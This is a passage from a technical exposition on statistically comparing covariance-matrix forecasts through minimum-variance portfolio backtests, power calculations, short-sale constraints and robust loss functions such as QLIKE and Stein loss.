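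Rigter applied these tests to the S&P 500 and the Dow. The table compares diagonal BEKK, the best model, with the others. The first three columns of numbers are for expected returns of (0.59, 0.81), and the last column combines all 11 vectors of expected returns.

| Diagonal BEKK against | Volatility gap | Unscaled statistic | Scaled statistic | Joint statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCC | 0.6% | 1.60 | 2.29 | 3.04 |
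| Orthogonal GARCH | 0.8% | 2.78 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| Asymmetric DCC | 0.4% | 1.21 | 1.51 | 2.08 |
| Constant matrix | 4.8% | 3.82 | 4.30 | 2.38 |

Rigter prints the 1.60 with a minus sign whichever model comes first. This must be a slip, because BEKK's portfolio had the lower volatility. BEKK's lead over DCC is significant only after scaling. The joint statistic favours BEKK over the constant matrix, even though the constant matrix gave the lower volatility for two of the 11 expected-return vectors, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.16). A significant joint result is therefore not evidence that one forecaster is better for every set of expected returns.

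### A bootstrap test for two variances

Some researchers instead use the F-test, which compares the ratio of two sample variances with its distribution for independent normal samples. Ledoit and Wolf (2011), in *Robust Performance Hypothesis Testing With the Variance*, explain why this is wrong for portfolios. The test assumes that the two portfolios' returns are uncorrelated, so it ignores the noise they share when they hold the same assets. With a correlation of 0.95, the gap between the variances has to be about three times as large as necessary before the test rejects. Fat tails have the opposite effect and make the test reject too often.

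Ledoit and Wolf work with Δ̂, the difference between the logarithms of the two sample variances, because its sampling error depends less on the level of volatility. Half of Δ̂ is the log ratio of the volatilities, and the standard error of that ratio is half the standard error of Δ̂. A standard error that allows for autocorrelation, like Newey and West's, gives a valid test in large samples. In small samples this standard error tends to be too low, so Ledoit and Wolf replace the critical value of 1.96 with one from a bootstrap.

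The bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive periods from the data, with replacement, and joins them into a new sample of the original length. It keeps the two portfolios' returns for each period together, which preserves their correlation, while the blocks preserve most of the dependence over time. In each new sample, the researcher calculates the log difference Δ\*, its standard error s\*, and the ratio |Δ\* − Δ̂|/s\*. The 95th percentile of this ratio over many samples, q, replaces 1.96. If s is the standard error in the original data, the 95% confidence interval is Δ̂ ± qs, and the test rejects equal variances if the interval excludes zero.

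Ledoit and Wolf simulated pairs of portfolios with equal variances over 120 periods, or ten years of monthly returns. A correct test at the 5% level should reject equal variances in 5% of the samples.

| Simulated returns | F-test | Autocorrelation-robust standard error | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent over time | 2.4% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Fat-tailed, independent over time | 11.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
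| Normal, autocorrelated | 3.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Fat-tailed, autocorrelated | 10.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

The robust standard error is only slightly inaccurate, so with thousands of daily returns the choice between it and the bootstrap should rarely matter. With 120 monthly returns, the bootstrap is safer. Both methods compare ordinary sample variances, so both have the bias that Voev found when weights change over time. Subtracting the assets' average returns first again helps.

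### How large a gap a backtest can detect

A researcher can estimate the precision of a backtest before running it. For normal returns with constant volatility, the logarithm of a sample variance has a sampling variance of about 2/T. If the two portfolios' returns have correlation ρ, the covariance between the two logarithms is about 2ρ²/T, so their difference has a variance of 4(1 − ρ²)/T. The log ratio of the volatilities is half of that difference, and its standard error is

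√((1 − ρ²)/T).

With a correlation of 0.95 and 1,000 days, the standard error of the gap is 0.99%, so an observed gap must be at least about 2% (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level. With 120 months, it must be at least 5.6%.

| Correlation between the portfolios | 1,000 days | 120 months | 7,560 days (30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.7% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
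| 0.99 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

These gaps are relative, so a 2% gap means 10.0% against 10.2%. If the true gap were exactly at the threshold, the test would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.95, that is 2.8% for 1,000 days and 8% for 120 months.

Correlation matters as much as the length of the test. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the standard error by more than half, the same reduction that almost five times as much data would give. A gap too small to be significant between two very different models can therefore be significant between two similar ones.

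Daily returns are also much better than monthly returns for this purpose. Ten years contain 120 months but about 2,520 trading days, and using daily data lowers the threshold from 5.6% to 1.2%. An investor who rebalances monthly still earns a return every day, so there is seldom a good reason to test on monthly returns.

The volatilities of 13.17% and 13.20% in Engle, Ledoit and Wolf's test differ by 0.2% in relative terms. Even with 30 years of daily returns, that difference would be significant only if the correlation between the two portfolios' returns exceeded about 0.995. In a test as short as Ranco's 231 days, with a correlation of 0.95, the volatilities would have to differ by 4% for the difference to be significant.

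Fat tails raise all these thresholds. If the two returns follow a joint t-distribution, the standard error grows by a factor of √(κ/3), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of fat tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution. With a kurtosis of 6, the thresholds at a correlation of 0.95 become 2.7% for 1,000 days and 7.9% for 120 months. Kazak and Pohlmeier (2018), in *Testing Out-of-Sample Portfolio Performance*, point out that a minimum-variance portfolio has fat-tailed returns even if the asset returns are normal. Its weights contain estimation error, so its risk varies from one period to the next.

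Tests that involve average returns have far less power. Kazak and Pohlmeier simulated a minimum-variance portfolio and an equally weighted one, and scored each by its average return minus a penalty for variance. They set the true difference between the scores 1% a year above its value under the null hypothesis. With 1,000 months of returns, more than 80 years, a two-sided test detected this about 13% of the time and a one-sided test about 20%. With 100 months, the two-sided test detected it about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would reject a true null hypothesis. Kazak and Pohlmeier conclude that low power largely explains why studies so often fail to show that optimised portfolios beat equal weights.

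### Comparing many forecasters

Testing many models separately against a benchmark is likely to produce a false winner. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64%. Halbert White's 2000 reality check tests all the rivals together. The null hypothesis is that no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, where the loss can be the squared return on the minimum-variance portfolio. A bootstrap estimates how large the best rival's lead would tend to be by luck alone, given the number of rivals.

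The test for superior predictive ability has the same null hypothesis as the reality check but more power. It standardises each rival's lead over the benchmark and limits the influence of clearly poor rivals, which can keep the reality check from detecting a good one. In either test, a rejection means that at least one rival is better than the benchmark, but a failure to reject does not show that the benchmark is the best model.

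The model confidence set compares models without a benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2003), in *Choosing the Best Volatility Models*, start with all the models and test the null hypothesis that their expected losses are equal. If the test rejects, they remove the model with the worst loss relative to the others, measured in standard errors, and test again. They stop when the test fails to reject. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown parameter.

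A large set may therefore mean that many models are equally good, or only that the data are insufficient to distinguish them. Hansen and colleagues compared 55 volatility models for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using 802 days of forecasts. With squared errors, one version of the procedure kept eight models at 75% confidence and 19 at 90%. The 11 additional models stayed in because excluding a model at higher confidence requires stronger evidence. To check the test's power, a researcher can include a forecaster that ought to be excluded, such as a constant covariance matrix. If it stays in the set, the inclusion of the other models is only weak evidence that they forecast well.

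### When a few months decide the result

Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2010), in *On the Forecasting Accuracy of Multivariate GARCH Models*, show how much a ranking can depend on short periods of turmoil. They compared 125 models on ten American stocks over 2,486 trading days from 1999 to 2008, using realized covariances from five-minute returns as the proxy. They scored the forecasts by statistical losses rather than portfolio variances. Euclidean loss is the sum of squared errors with each covariance counted once, and Stein loss ranks forecasts exactly as QLIKE does. The table gives the number of models in the 75% confidence set.

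| Period | Days | Lowest average Euclidean loss | Models left, Euclidean loss | Models left, Stein loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2,486 | 3.47 | 39 | 10 |
| Dot-com boom and bust | 1,050 | 2.75 | 38 | 2 |
| Calm markets, 2003–2007 | 1,080 | 0.33 | 74 | 12 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–2008 | 356 | 14.58 | 39 | 26 |

The model with the lowest Euclidean loss in the full sample was an orthogonal GARCH model in which volatility rises more after prices fall than after they rise. It also had the lowest loss during the financial crisis. Its average losses imply that about 60% of its total loss came from the crisis, which made up 14% of the days, and only about 6% came from the calm period, which made up 43%. The procedure rejected this model as inferior in the calm period, but its performance there barely affected its overall rank.

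Even so, 74 models remained in the set for the calm period. Laurent and colleagues suggest that most models forecast adequately when volatility is low and changes slowly. They also warn that the procedure can keep a weak model whose losses are erratic, because it divides each model's excess loss by its standard error. Several other orthogonal models seem to have remained for this reason, although they ranked only between 37th and 62nd. A more precise proxy, based on one-minute returns, reduced the full-sample set from 39 models to 25.

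Laurent and colleagues also ran the test for superior predictive ability with a simpler benchmark, a DCC model whose volatilities respond more to price falls than to price rises. The best models were not significantly better than this benchmark in any of the periods.

Crises have less effect on portfolio variance than on Euclidean loss, which grows with the fourth power of volatility, but they can still decide a close comparison. A plot of the running total of dₜ shows whether one forecaster's lead built up steadily or came from a few weeks. Testing calm and turbulent periods separately is also useful, although each test has fewer days and so less power.

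An investor who cares most about losses in a crisis may reasonably want the crisis to count heavily. But a sample with only one or two crises contains little evidence about how the forecasters would do in the next one, however many calm days it includes.

### Testing a whole range of portfolios

A test on one portfolio can miss a difference that appears in others, but testing many portfolios again risks false winners. Barendse and Patton calculate a Diebold–Mariano statistic for each of many portfolio weights or levels of risk aversion, and take the largest. They then use a block bootstrap to estimate the distribution of this maximum under the null hypothesis that A is at least as good as B throughout the range. If the values tested are close enough together, this approximates a test of every value in a continuous range.

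The two usual alternatives did poorly in their simulations. A Wald test, which checks whether all the average differences are zero, rejected a true null hypothesis up to 50% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the differences, which is hard to estimate when there are many similar portfolios. Engle and Colacito's joint test uses the same kind of inverse, so applying it to a very large number of expected-return vectors is also risky.

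The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 portfolios, a one-sided test then needs a statistic of 3.89 instead of 1.64, as though all 1,000 results were unrelated. Barendse and Patton simulated forecasts of loss limits for portfolios of 30 assets over 2,000 days. With 31 portfolios, the Bonferroni test detected the better model 62% of the time and the new test 65%. With 1,000 portfolios, the rates were 15% and 64%. The new test can reject a true null hypothesis too often in small samples. In a simulation that compared investors' average utility over 500 periods, it did so in 9% to 13% of the samples instead of 5%.

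Running the test in both directions has four possible outcomes. A may be significantly better in some part of the range and B in none of it, or the reverse. There may be no significant difference anywhere. Or each may be significantly better in a different part of the range, in which case the choice depends on the investor.

Barendse and Patton say that one method dominates another if it is significantly better somewhere in the range tested and significantly worse nowhere, so a method can dominate without being significantly better across the whole range. Using monthly returns on 30 American industry portfolios from 1926 to 2017, they compared equal weights with a minimum-variance portfolio for investors with a risk aversion between 1 and 10. Equal weights dominated over that range, but the advantage was clear only for a risk aversion below about 3. Between 5 and 10, neither portfolio was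 significantly better. The scores also depend on average returns, so they are not evidence about the covariance forecasts alone.

In another application, Barendse and Patton compared how well DCC and RiskMetrics forecast the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only 5% of the time. They used 20 years of returns on the same industries and 1,000 sets of fixed portfolio weights. Over the full period they found no significant difference. In the first half, RiskMetrics was significantly better for some portfolios (p = 0.03), and DCC was significantly better for none. Neither a test on the equally weighted portfolio alone (p = 0.15) nor the Bonferroni test (p = 0.80) detected this. In the second half the evidence favoured DCC, but not significantly.

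## What a minimum-variance comparison does not reveal

Even if a significance test finds that one forecaster's minimum-variance portfolio is less volatile than another's, that forecaster may still have the wrong correlations and the wrong level of risk. The portfolio weights can be right even when both of these are wrong.

### Different matrices with the same weights

Take again the first two-asset example, with variances of 0.04 and 0.09, a covariance of 0.018 and 76.6% of the minimum-variance portfolio in asset 1. Now suppose a forecaster predicts variances of 0.022 and 0.072 and no correlation at all. The formula for two assets gives

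w₁ = 0.072 / (0.022 + 0.072) = 0.072 / 0.094,

which is exactly the right weight. All three numbers in the forecast are wrong, but regret is zero.

The forecast equals the true matrix with 0.018 subtracted from every entry. Adding a number b to every entry of Σ changes a portfolio's variance by b(w′1)². For a fully invested portfolio, that change is b whatever the weights, so the portfolio with the lowest variance stays the same. Here b is the variance of a shock that moves all returns by the same amount, which a fully invested portfolio cannot diversify away. Multiplying Σ by a positive constant doesn't change the weights either, so any positive definite matrix aΣ + b11′ with a > 0 gives the same minimum-variance portfolio as Σ. With three or more assets, some matrices not of this form do too.

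All the forecasts in the table have this form. The last column gives the true volatility of one unit of asset 1 after an investor uses the forecast to hedge it with asset 2.

| Added to every entry | Forecast volatilities | Forecast correlation | Weight on asset 1 | Forecast volatility of the portfolio | True volatility after hedging asset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | 10.0%, 24.5% | −0.49 | 76.6% | 7.0% | 22.5% |
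| −0.018 | 14.8%, 26.8% | 0 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 0 (true matrix) | 20.0%, 30.0% | 0.30 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| +0.100 | 37.4%, 43.6% | 0.72 | 76.6% | 36.7% | 22.9% |

The four forecasts tie in a minimum-variance test, and would do so at any forecast correlation between −1 and 1, given a suitable number in the first column. But they imply very different hedges. The correct hedge is to sell 0.2 units of asset 2. An investor using the first forecast would buy 0.2 units, and one using the last would sell 0.62. Both would have more risk than if they had not hedged.

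An error in the forecast variance of the market affects the portfolio weights only because stocks have different betas. If most betas are close to one, the error adds nearly the same amount to every entry of the covariance matrix and changes the weights little. A tie between two forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are equally accurate. Johansson and colleagues found that even the simplest forecasters did well in portfolio problems, which may be partly because those problems don't require a very accurate matrix.

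### Forecasts of the wrong size

A minimum-variance test also doesn't detect the error in a forecast like A, where every entry is 1.5 times its true value. The error matters to investors who use the forecast to decide how much to hold. An investor who wants 10% volatility would hold too little and get 8.2%. With the zero-correlation forecast, the same investor would hold too much and get 14.4%.

Detecting such errors requires comparing the portfolio's forecast variance, w′Hw, with what happened. Patton and Sheppard suggest treating the portfolio as a single asset and running a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, a standard check on forecasts of any kind:

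(w′r)² = α + β w′Hw + error.

If the forecast is right and the expected return is small enough to ignore, α is 0 and β is 1. If the forecast is 1.5 times the true variance, β is 2/3. Patton and Sheppard recommend dividing both sides by the forecast variance first, so that turbulent days do not dominate. In their single-asset simulations, this made the test much better at detecting bad forecasts.

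A common shortcut for reducing the influence of large returns is to regress the absolute return on the forecast volatility. The expected absolute value of a normal return is only about 0.80 times its volatility, so the slope is about 0.80 even for a perfect forecast. With enough data, a test that the slope equals one would therefore reject even the true covariance matrix.

### Why optimized portfolios look safer than they are

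An optimizer can create a calibration error even when each entry of the matrix is right on average. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) gives an example with two assets that both have a true volatility of 10%. A manager estimates each volatility from ten returns and buys the asset with the lower estimate. Over many repetitions, the manager's forecasts average 8.7%, because the lower of the two estimates is usually too low. An investor who always holds the first asset has no such bias. In half of the repetitions, the manager and this investor hold the same asset and have seen the same data, but they should forecast different risks because they chose the asset differently.

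With many assets the effect is much larger. Let p be the number of assets, n the number of observations and q = p/n. Suppose every asset has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, so the best portfolio has equal weights and a variance of 1/p. The eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are all 1, but those of the sample matrix S spread between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)², or from 0.09 to 2.91 when q = 0.5. The optimizer puts too much money into the combinations of assets that appear to have almost no risk.

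The forecast variance of its portfolio is 1/(1′S⁻¹1), and the true variance is 1′S⁻²1/(1′S⁻¹1)². In large samples, random matrix theory gives

1′S⁻¹1 ≈ p/(1 − q) and 1′S⁻²1 ≈ p/(1 − q)³.

Substituting these values, the forecast variance is (1 − q)/p and the true variance is 1/((1 − q)p). The forecast is too low by a factor of 1 − q even for the best possible portfolio, and the investor's actual portfolio is worse than that one by a factor of 1/(1 − q). Together,

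true variance / forecast variance ≈ 1/(1 − q)².

Pafka and Kondor (2002) derived both parts of this result in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* and checked them by simulation. The table compares their simulated volatility ratios for 500 assets with those the formula gives.

| Assets / observations | Forecast variance / lowest possible | True variance / lowest possible | True / forecast variance | True / forecast volatility | Simulated volatility ratio |
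|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Shepard simulated a ratio of assets to observations of 1/2, with 50 assets and 100 observations. The forecast volatility was too low by a factor of two on average, as the formula predicts. An investor with 500 stocks and four years of daily returns has roughly the same ratio.

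El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, proves the forecast half of the result for any true covariance matrix. His theorem implies that, with p assets and n days, the forecast variance of a minimum-variance portfolio equals the lowest possible variance times a chi-squared variable with n − p degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1. This factor averages (n − p)/(n − 1), or 0.60 for 100 assets and 250 days. The other half does not depend on the true matrix either, because any set of assets can be rewritten as uncorrelated combinations with equal variances. *Consistent Estimation of the High-Dimensional Efficient Frontier* (2024) likewise finds that the biases in sample estimates of the best trade-offs between risk and return depend only on p/n.

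The formula assumes that returns are normal and independent over time, with a constant covariance matrix. It also assumes that the investor uses the plain sample matrix, has more observations than assets and faces no limits on the weights, and that both p and n − p are large. It doesn't apply to a shrinkage estimator or to DCC. For a factor model, Shepard replaces the number of assets with the much smaller number of factors, which reduces the bias considerably.

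The understatement is usually worse in real markets. El Karoui shows that it is larger when assets all become volatile together, giving returns fat tails. Using sample means to meet a required return also increases it. He also finds that the standard bootstrap generally misestimates this bias, so resampling returns is not a safe way to correct it.

Pafka and Kondor tested the formula on American stocks from 1991 to 1996. They used 600 days of returns to form portfolios of 100 stocks, then measured the portfolios' volatility over the next 600 days. Realized volatility was 1.36 times the forecast, compared with 1.19 in the simulations. Swapping the two periods gave 1.44, so a general rise in volatility does not explain the gap. When they put alternate days into the two samples, the ratio fell to 1.22. Sampling noise therefore seems to account for about half of the original understatement, and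 changes in the market between the two periods seem to account for most of the rest.

Shepard used a larger sample of about 1,800 American stocks over the ten years to April 2009. He divided each day's portfolio return by its forecast volatility and took the standard deviation of the results, which should be 1. For optimized portfolios of 10 to 100 stocks, it was always well above 1. Dividing the forecast volatility by 1 − p/n beforehand removed nearly all of the bias. Random portfolios of the same stocks had little bias even without this correction, so the optimization caused the bias. Pafka and Kondor's simulations also gave an unbiased volatility forecast for an equally weighted portfolio of 100 assets, with as few as 100 observations.

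A minimum-variance comparison captures only part of this problem. At q = 0.5, the sample matrix's portfolio has a realized variance twice the lowest possible, which will lower the matrix's ranking. But the matrix also forecast a variance of only half the lowest possible, and a table of realized volatilities would not show that.

### How a ban on short sales changes the matrix

Investors often cannot sell short. A ban on short selling makes optimized portfolios less extreme, but it also makes forecasts harder to tell apart. In *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, Jagannathan and Ma (2003) explain why by showing that a ban has the same effect as changing the covariance matrix.

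With no negative weights allowed, the condition for the lowest forecast variance becomes

Hw = λ₀1 + λ.

Here λᵢ is zero for every asset in the portfolio. For an asset the investor leaves out, it is the amount by which that asset's covariance with the portfolio exceeds the common value λ₀, and it cannot be negative. Define a new matrix

H̃ = H − λ1′ − 1λ′.

The weights sum to one, and λ′w is zero because λᵢ is positive only where wᵢ is zero. Therefore H̃w = Hw − λ = λ₀1, which is the condition for an unrestricted minimum-variance portfolio under H̃. An investor who is banned from selling short thus holds the same portfolio as one who may sell short but uses H̃.

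In H̃, the covariance of assets i and j is lower by λᵢ + λⱼ. The largest reductions are for assets on which the ban on short sales binds most tightly, which typically have high covariances with the others. In a noisy matrix, the highest covariances are more likely than not to be overestimates, so lowering them tends to help. If they are really that high, the ban introduces an error. Jagannathan and Ma point out that a dominant market factor would justify large short positions even without estimation error, which is why they call the constraints "wrong".

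Suppose a forecaster gets the variances of the two assets right but puts the covariance at 0.05 instead of 0.018. Without a ban on short sales, the portfolio is 133% long in asset 1 and 33% short in asset 2, and its true volatility is 25.5%. With the ban, the investor holds only asset 1, and the volatility is 20.0%. Here λ₂ is 0.01, so H̃ has a covariance of 0.04, which is closer to the true value, but its variance for asset 2 is 0.07 instead of the correct 0.09. A second forecaster, with the same variances but a covariance of 0.045, does clearly better than the first without the ban, with a volatility of 21.7%. With the ban, both forecasts lead to a volatility of 20.0%, as would any other forecast with the same variances and a covariance of 0.04 or more.

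If returns are normal and H is the sample matrix, H̃ is also the maximum likelihood estimate among matrices whose minimum-variance weights are not negative. *A Note on “Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios”* (Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, 2019) corrects the original proof, which omitted a term that matters when holdings also have an upper limit. The results stand, and the proof was already right for a ban on short sales alone. The missing term subtracts the same number from every entry of the matrix, so it does not affect the weights. Jagannathan and colleagues also note that the restricted portfolio is the unrestricted minimum-variance portfolio of many other matrices. The ban is thus equivalent to one particular kind of shrinkage, but the resulting weights do not identify the matrix.

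### What the ban does to a comparison

Jagannathan and Ma found that, with short sales banned, the sample covariance matrix did as well as factor models, shrinkage estimators and estimates from daily data. Husmann, Shivarova and Steinert (2019), in *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios*, ran the same comparison with and without the ban. They used two years of daily returns to choose portfolios of 250 stocks each month from 1992 to 2018, so the ratio of stocks to observations (p/n) was about 0.5. The estimators they compared included POET, a factor model that keeps the larger correlations among the stocks' residual returns, and the graphical lasso, which sets many entries of the inverse covariance matrix to zero.

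| Estimator | Volatility, short sales allowed | Volatility, short sales banned |
|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix | 12.16% | 11.05% |
| Linear shrinkage towards equal variances and no correlation | 10.74% | 11.05% |
| Linear shrinkage towards equal correlations | 10.60% | 11.00% |
| POET | 10.41% | 11.01% |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 10.20% | 11.10% |
| Graphical lasso | 10.17% | 11.07% |
| Graphical lasso, tuned on portfolio variance | 10.08% | 10.99% |

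The ban reduced the gap between the best and worst of these estimators from 2.08 percentage points to 0.11. It improved the sample matrix's result and worsened all the others. Nonlinear shrinkage fell from third place to last, although its difference from the sample matrix under the ban was not significant. Husmann and colleagues chose their stocks from companies that survived the whole period, but that is unlikely to explain why the volatilities converge.

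A ban on short sales also makes the portfolios more alike, so a significance test can detect smaller differences between them. Under the ban, POET's lead of 0.04 points over the sample matrix was significant. Every other estimator in the table had beaten the sample matrix significantly when short sales were allowed, but with the ban most of the gaps shrank too much to remain significant, even with the more precise test.

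An inequality explains why banning short sales both protects a portfolio from errors in the covariance matrix and makes the comparison less informative about them. The error in a portfolio's forecast variance is at most its gross exposure squared times the largest error in any entry of the matrix. Without short sales, gross exposure is 1, so the variance error cannot exceed the largest error in the matrix. Ammon and Heinz's best unrestricted portfolio had an average gross exposure of 4.55, at which the limit is almost 21 times as high.

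Banning short sales sometimes widens the differences between forecasts instead of hiding them. In Ammon and Heinz's test, the gap between their best dynamic model and a static matrix was 2.3 points with short sales and 3.5 points without. Their model's main strength was forecasting the volatilities of individual stocks, which an investor can act on without short sales by buying more of one stock and less of another. Husmann and colleagues' estimators differed mainly in how they handled sampling noise, which harms portfolios mostly by producing large opposing long and short positions that a ban prevents.

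Supporters of a ban on short selling argue that a test should resemble the forecast's intended use. Many funds are not allowed to sell short, and an unrestricted portfolio can need more leverage and trading than any client would accept. Such a fund gains nothing from a better forecast of hedges it cannot hold. Opponents argue that the ban corrects bad forecasts before the researcher can compare them. If two forecasts then tie, the researcher cannot tell whether they are equally good or the ban has corrected the worse one, and the result may not carry over to investors with fewer restrictions. The fund's own limits are the right ones when choosing a model for a particular fund, but the unrestricted test is better for judging covariance forecasts in general. Running both takes little extra work. A cap on gross exposure, such as 1.6, is a reasonable compromise.

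### Testing more portfolios

Different covariance matrices can produce the same minimum-variance portfolio. To address this, Patton and Sheppard propose testing portfolios of different subsets of the assets. They call for at least as many portfolios as the matrix has distinct entries, which is 5,050 for 100 assets.

Comparing realized variances across subsets of the assets cannot detect a number added to every entry of the matrix, because every entry of each subset's matrix changes by the same number. The zero-correlation forecast would therefore tie with the true matrix again, however many subsets the researcher tries. Using subsets works if the researcher also compares each portfolio's forecast variance with its realized variance. The 100 single assets then test the variance forecasts, and the 4,950 pairs test the covariance forecasts.

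Testing every pair of stocks involves many overlapping tests, so some forecasts may win by chance. Results for pairs are also weak evidence of whether the matrix will behave well when an optimizer combines all 100 stocks, because the most dangerous combinations may involve dozens of them. Drawing a few dozen random subsets of 50 or 100 stocks, much as Shepard did, requires fewer tests and is closer to actual use, although it cannot check every entry in the matrix.

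Using several target portfolios, one to hedge each of the p assets, is more efficient. The hedge for asset k depends only on the proportions within column k of H⁻¹. If a forecaster gets all p hedges right, each column of H⁻¹ is a multiple of the corresponding column of Σ⁻¹. Because both matrices are symmetric, the multiple must be the same for any two assets whose shared entry in Σ⁻¹ is non-zero. If such entries link all the assets, directly or through other assets, the forecast can be wrong only in scale. For 100 assets, this test takes 100 portfolios instead of 5,050.

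Different forecasters may perform best for different targets, as they did in Harris and Nguyen's tests, so the researcher may have to decide which portfolios matter most. Hedging tests also do not measure how well a forecast captures the level of risk, since doubling every entry of the matrix leaves every hedge unchanged.

### Reporting the ratio of realized to forecast variance

To check the level of the variance forecasts, the researcher can divide each day's squared portfolio return by the variance forecast for that day and report the average beside the portfolio's volatility. The average should be close to 1. This check needs no new portfolios or data. Also calculating the average for an equally weighted portfolio helps identify the cause of an error.

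| Forecast | Ratio for the minimum-variance portfolio | Ratio for equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| True matrix | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every entry 1.5 times too large | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Zero-correlation forecast | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| Sample matrix, p/n = 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

If both ratios are wrong by the same factor, the forecast may only need rescaling. If only the optimized portfolio has a high ratio, the optimizer is probably exploiting noise, and shrinkage or a longer estimation window should help. Different errors can produce similar ratios, so these patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it.

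Over 1,000 days, the ratio is precise enough to detect a forecast variance that is 1.5 times too large. If returns are normal and the forecast is right, the ratio's standard error is √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%. With a kurtosis of 6, it is about 7%. An average near 1 can still hide forecasts that are too high in calm markets and too low in crises, so the researcher should also calculate the ratio separately for days with high and low forecast variance. Each of these ratios is less precise because it uses fewer days.

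## Likelihood-based losses and the evidence on which criterion selects better

QLIKE, the loss derived from the Gaussian likelihood, is the main alternative to portfolio variance. On average it is lowest only for the true covariance matrix, so it separates forecasts that tie in a minimum-variance comparison. Some researchers have found that selecting models by QLIKE yields better models than selecting them by portfolio variance, even when the models are used to choose portfolios.

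### Losses that noise does not distort

A loss is robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way, on average, under every unbiased proxy S as under the true matrix Σ. Squared Frobenius loss is robust because

E‖H − S‖² = ‖H − Σ‖² + E‖S − Σ‖².

The last term comes from noise in the proxy. It is the same for every forecast H, so it cancels when a researcher compares two of them.

Scoring variance forecasts on a log scale can favor forecasts that are too low. One such loss is (log r² − log h)², where h is the variance forecast and r is the day's return. Its expected value is lowest when log h equals the expected value of log r². For a normal return with variance σ², that is log σ² − 1.27, so the best h is 0.28σ² rather than the true variance. The proportional loss (r²/h − 1)² favors forecasts that are too high. Its expected value is lowest when h is E[r⁴]/E[r²], which is 3σ² for a normal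 return.

Patton and Sheppard simulated this effect for a single asset. The table shows the forecast that minimizes expected loss, as a multiple of the true variance. The first three columns of numbers use a model in which volatility changes smoothly, and the last uses one in which it behaves almost as if it jumped.

| Loss | Squared daily return | 30-minute returns | 5-minute returns | 5-minute returns, jump-like volatility |
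|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and QLIKE (same result) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Squared error of volatilities | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.02 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 6.70 |
| Absolute error | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Absolute proportional error | 2.37 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 2.98 |

Five-minute returns nearly remove the problem when volatility changes smoothly, but not when it jumps. Since nobody knows in advance which case describes the market better, a robust loss is the safer choice even with a good proxy.

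For a minimum-variance investor these biases matter less than their size suggests, because a factor common to all assets leaves the weights unchanged. A bias that differs between assets does change the weights. Patton and Sheppard's formulas imply that the log loss favours a forecast of 0.28 times the true variance for an asset with normal returns, but 0.22 times for one with t-distributed returns and six degrees of freedom. If two such assets are uncorrelated and have equal variances, an investor using these forecasts would put 56% in the fat-tailed one instead of 50%. The portfolio variance would be only 1.3% above the minimum, although both variance forecasts would be more than 70% too low.

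### One form for three losses

Laurent and colleagues extended the theory of robust losses to whole matrices. Their sufficient condition is that the curvature of the loss with respect to the proxy does not depend on the forecast, so that noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's score. They also show that a robust loss has to take the form

L(S, H) = C(H) − C(S) + tr[G(H)(S − H)],

where C turns a covariance matrix into a single number and G(H) is the matrix of its derivatives. Choosing C(H) = −tr(H²) gives squared Frobenius loss. Choosing C(H) = log|H| gives Stein loss,

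tr(H⁻¹S) − log|H⁻¹S| − p,

which is QLIKE shifted so that a perfect forecast scores zero.

Portfolio variance fits the same form. Let C(H) be 1/(1′H⁻¹1), the lowest portfolio variance possible under H. Its derivative matrix is ww′, where w is the vector of weights built from H, and the formula becomes w′Sw − C(S). With the true matrix in place of S, this is regret. The portfolio criterion is therefore robust to noise for the same reason as the other two. But it fails one of Laurent and colleagues' conditions, that C must curve downwards in every direction. C changes linearly when a forecaster rescales H or adds a constant to every entry, so forecasts that differ only in these ways tie.

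Many familiar losses fail the test. Laurent and colleagues list the sum of absolute errors, the proportional version of Frobenius loss, two logarithmic versions, and a distance based on the correlation between two matrices. Even the ordinary Frobenius loss fails, because taking the square root makes the curvature depend on the forecast. With one asset, this loss equals the absolute error. In the table, absolute error favours a forecast of less than half the true variance when the proxy is a squared daily return.

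Laurent and colleagues also measured the damage in a simulation with two assets. They generated 500 samples from a known model, fitted ten models to each, including the correct one, and scored 500 daily forecasts. With robust losses, the correct model came first in 50% to 54% of the samples when they scored against the true matrix, and its lead held up as they made the proxy noisier. With three losses that are not robust, the correct model's share of first places fell:

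| Loss | Precise proxy | Proxy from 12-hour returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 50% | 38% |
| Proportional Frobenius | 36% | 22% |
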